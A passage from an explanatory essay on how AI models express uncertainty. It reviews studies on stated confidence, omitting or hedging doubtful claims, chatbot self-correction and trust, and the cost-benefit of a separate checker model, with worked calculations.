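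The rating also depends on how the developer asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and rephrased the question about confidence, and the ratings for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed 80% in one direction or the other. If an interface showed "high confidence" above 80%, the label on those answers would depend on the phrasing of an instruction that users never see. Ulmer and colleagues found that the conversation can have a similar effect. When they told several older commercial models to play roles such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch, the models' calibration changed sharply even though the questions were identical.

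Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence better predicted whether a model would stand by its answer or abstain than whether the answer was correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their internal states contained useful information about which answers were wrong.

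### Leaving the doubtful part out

Omission avoids having to explain confidence to readers. Do and Geyer's comparison of omission with highlighting also tested how well people judged the facts. The participants, all employees of the researchers' company, each read four biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. They saw one of five versions, with a link to the person's Wikipedia page. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

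| Version of the biography | Trust, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing the doubtful parts or making them vaguer clearly led to better judgements than highlighting them. Neither removal nor vaguer wording was clearly better than the plain text on this measure, so the study is stronger evidence against these highlights than in favour of omission. Human annotators had identified the errors in advance, so the highlights should have made the task easy. People may have done poorly because they relied on the highlights without understanding them. They opened the Wikipedia page for 37% of the highlighted biographies and 58% of the plain ones, though that difference could be due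 to chance.

The test also favoured omission. Readers of the shortened biographies had never seen the false statements that the researchers later asked about, so they had little reason to accept them. The shortened versions lost no true statements, because the researchers treated the annotators' verdicts as correct. A real system would delete some true statements too. A visible "[..]" marked the deleted passages, so readers could see that something was missing.

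Whether omission is better than a hedge depends on what readers do with the hedge. Suppose a claim is 70% likely to be right. Learning it is worth 1 to the user if it is true, believing it costs 5 if it is false, and checking it costs 0.2. Then the average values are:

| What happens | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| The assistant omits the claim | 0 |
| The assistant hedges, and the user believes the claim anyway | 0.7 − (0.3 × 5) = −0.8 |
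| The assistant hedges, and the user checks the claim | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |

If a share *c* of users check and the rest believe the claim anyway, the hedge is better than omission when

$$0.5\,c - 0.8\,(1-c) > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c > \frac{0.8}{1.3} \approx 0.62$$

In the Theta experiment, people opened sources much less often than that, so with these invented values, omitting the claim would usually be better. But if people who don't check the claim disregard it instead of believing it, hedging is never worse than omitting it. The better choice also depends on the user. An editor who will check everything benefits from seeing a doubtful claim, but someone looking up a drug dose in a hurry may be safer without one.

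Making a statement vaguer often avoids the choice. "In the 1970s" is more likely to be true than "1974" and is still useful to someone who only wants a rough idea. Do and Geyer warn that vaguer statements don't suit every subject, since medical decisions often need exact figures.

An assistant that declines to answer omits the whole reply. Suppose it would get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If it declines 10 questions, including five it would have got wrong, it makes five errors in 90 answers. Its error rate falls from 10% to 5.6%, but it also withholds five correct answers. Do and Geyer cite an experiment in which people were less frustrated by a refusal that offered related help than by one that didn't.

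An assistant can also ask the user for missing information. Poelitz and colleagues tested how often newer models would do this in the puzzle task. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 asked at 22.3% of the points where GPT-4.1 had placed the wrong piece, compared with 11.1% of the points where it had placed the right one. Its questions were therefore fairly well targeted, though it still didn't ask at most of the points where GPT-4.1 had made a mistake.

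### Chatbots that correct themselves

A retraction comes after the user has read the claim, and perhaps acted on it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who delivers the correction. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk about food and hobbies and then stated a common health myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't sleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. The table gives average results on seven-point scales.

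| Who corrected the myth | Fall in belief | Trust in Drew | Drew's perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections lowered belief by similar amounts. Dr. Kerry, a separate corrector, did no better than Drew, but the groups were small, and by a rough calculation Dr. Kerry's true advantage could be as large as one point. The effect on trust was clearer. People trusted Drew more when it corrected itself, and several described the correction as a sign of honesty. In the Dr. Kerry group, one participant suspected Drew of "being super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

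Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't establish that, because they did not measure trust before the error or include a group that saw no correction. Trust in Drew may have fallen in all three groups, but fallen less when Drew corrected itself. The conversation also took about 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether the correction's effect would last or whether people would forgive a second mistake.

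The extra trust may not be deserved. A chatbot that corrects one of its errors shows that it can find some, but not how many it missed. One participant reasoned that because Drew could correct misinformation, its other statements were more trustworthy. The implied truth effect works the same way in a conversation, where users may assume that a statement the assistant never retracts has been checked. Drew's makers had scripted both the error and the correction, so Drew left no error uncorrected.

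### Whether an author can judge its own text

There is a good argument that people should take an assistant's warning about its own answer more seriously than anyone else's. A developer wants its assistant to look reliable, so an admission of doubt runs against the developer's interest, and witnesses are more believable when their testimony harms their own case. Hedging can also help the speaker. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged held up better.

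This argument applies only when the author gives something up by issuing the warning. A developer who puts a vague hedge on every answer gives up very little and is protected from blame. A warning on a particular answer is a more meaningful admission, particularly if most answers have none.

The opposing argument is that an assistant tends to miss its own mistakes, and the puzzle task illustrates how. When Poelitz and colleagues surrounded the intended piece with similar ones, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often moved their confidence from the right piece to a single lookalike instead of dividing it among the similar pieces. Meyer and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked each question three more times. All three new answers repeated the original error for two of Claude's eight mistakes and four of DeepSeek's nine.

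The available evidence suggests that knowing when an answer is wrong is a bigger problem for an assistant than being believed when it says so. People heeded the hedges in the puzzle task even though they came from the AI that had made the move, and accurate hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 57% to 36%. People also accepted Drew's correction about as readily as an expert's. In both cases, however, the researchers had decided where the errors were. None of these experiments tested credibility directly by giving people the same warning and varying only whether it appeared to come from the assistant or from a separate checker.

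### When a second checker is worth its cost

A separate model can catch errors that the model that wrote the answer would repeat, but only if it checks the part of the answer that contains them. To address the misleading highlights in their arithmetic and reading experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate each highlight on whether it marked an important fact and matched the corresponding fact in the question. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones, so a low rating was some evidence of an error. But they did not ask it to check the reasoning, and it still gave high ratings to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers.

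The value of a second checker depends on how many errors it finds that the assistant would have missed. Let *q* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the extra share of errors that the second checker catches, *H* the harm an error does, and *k* the cost of checking one answer, including delays and false alarms. The check is worth having when

$$q\,d\,H > k$$

If 5% of answers are wrong and the second checker catches an extra 30% of the errors, it prevents 15 errors in every 1,000 answers. If it costs one cent per answer, it pays for itself when an error does more than about 67 cents of harm. For an assistant that is wrong only 1% of the time, that threshold rises to about $3.33. An independent check therefore makes sense for drug doses and legal deadlines, but may not for film trivia.

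Users seem to have similar priorities. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-playing and games.

A developer could save money by sending only low-confidence answers to the second checker. This would catch many ordinary mistakes but miss any error that the assistant states confidently, where outside checking is most needed. Choosing answers by how much harm a mistake could do avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence. The developer could also check a random sample of confident answers on other subjects to estimate how often confident answers are wrong.
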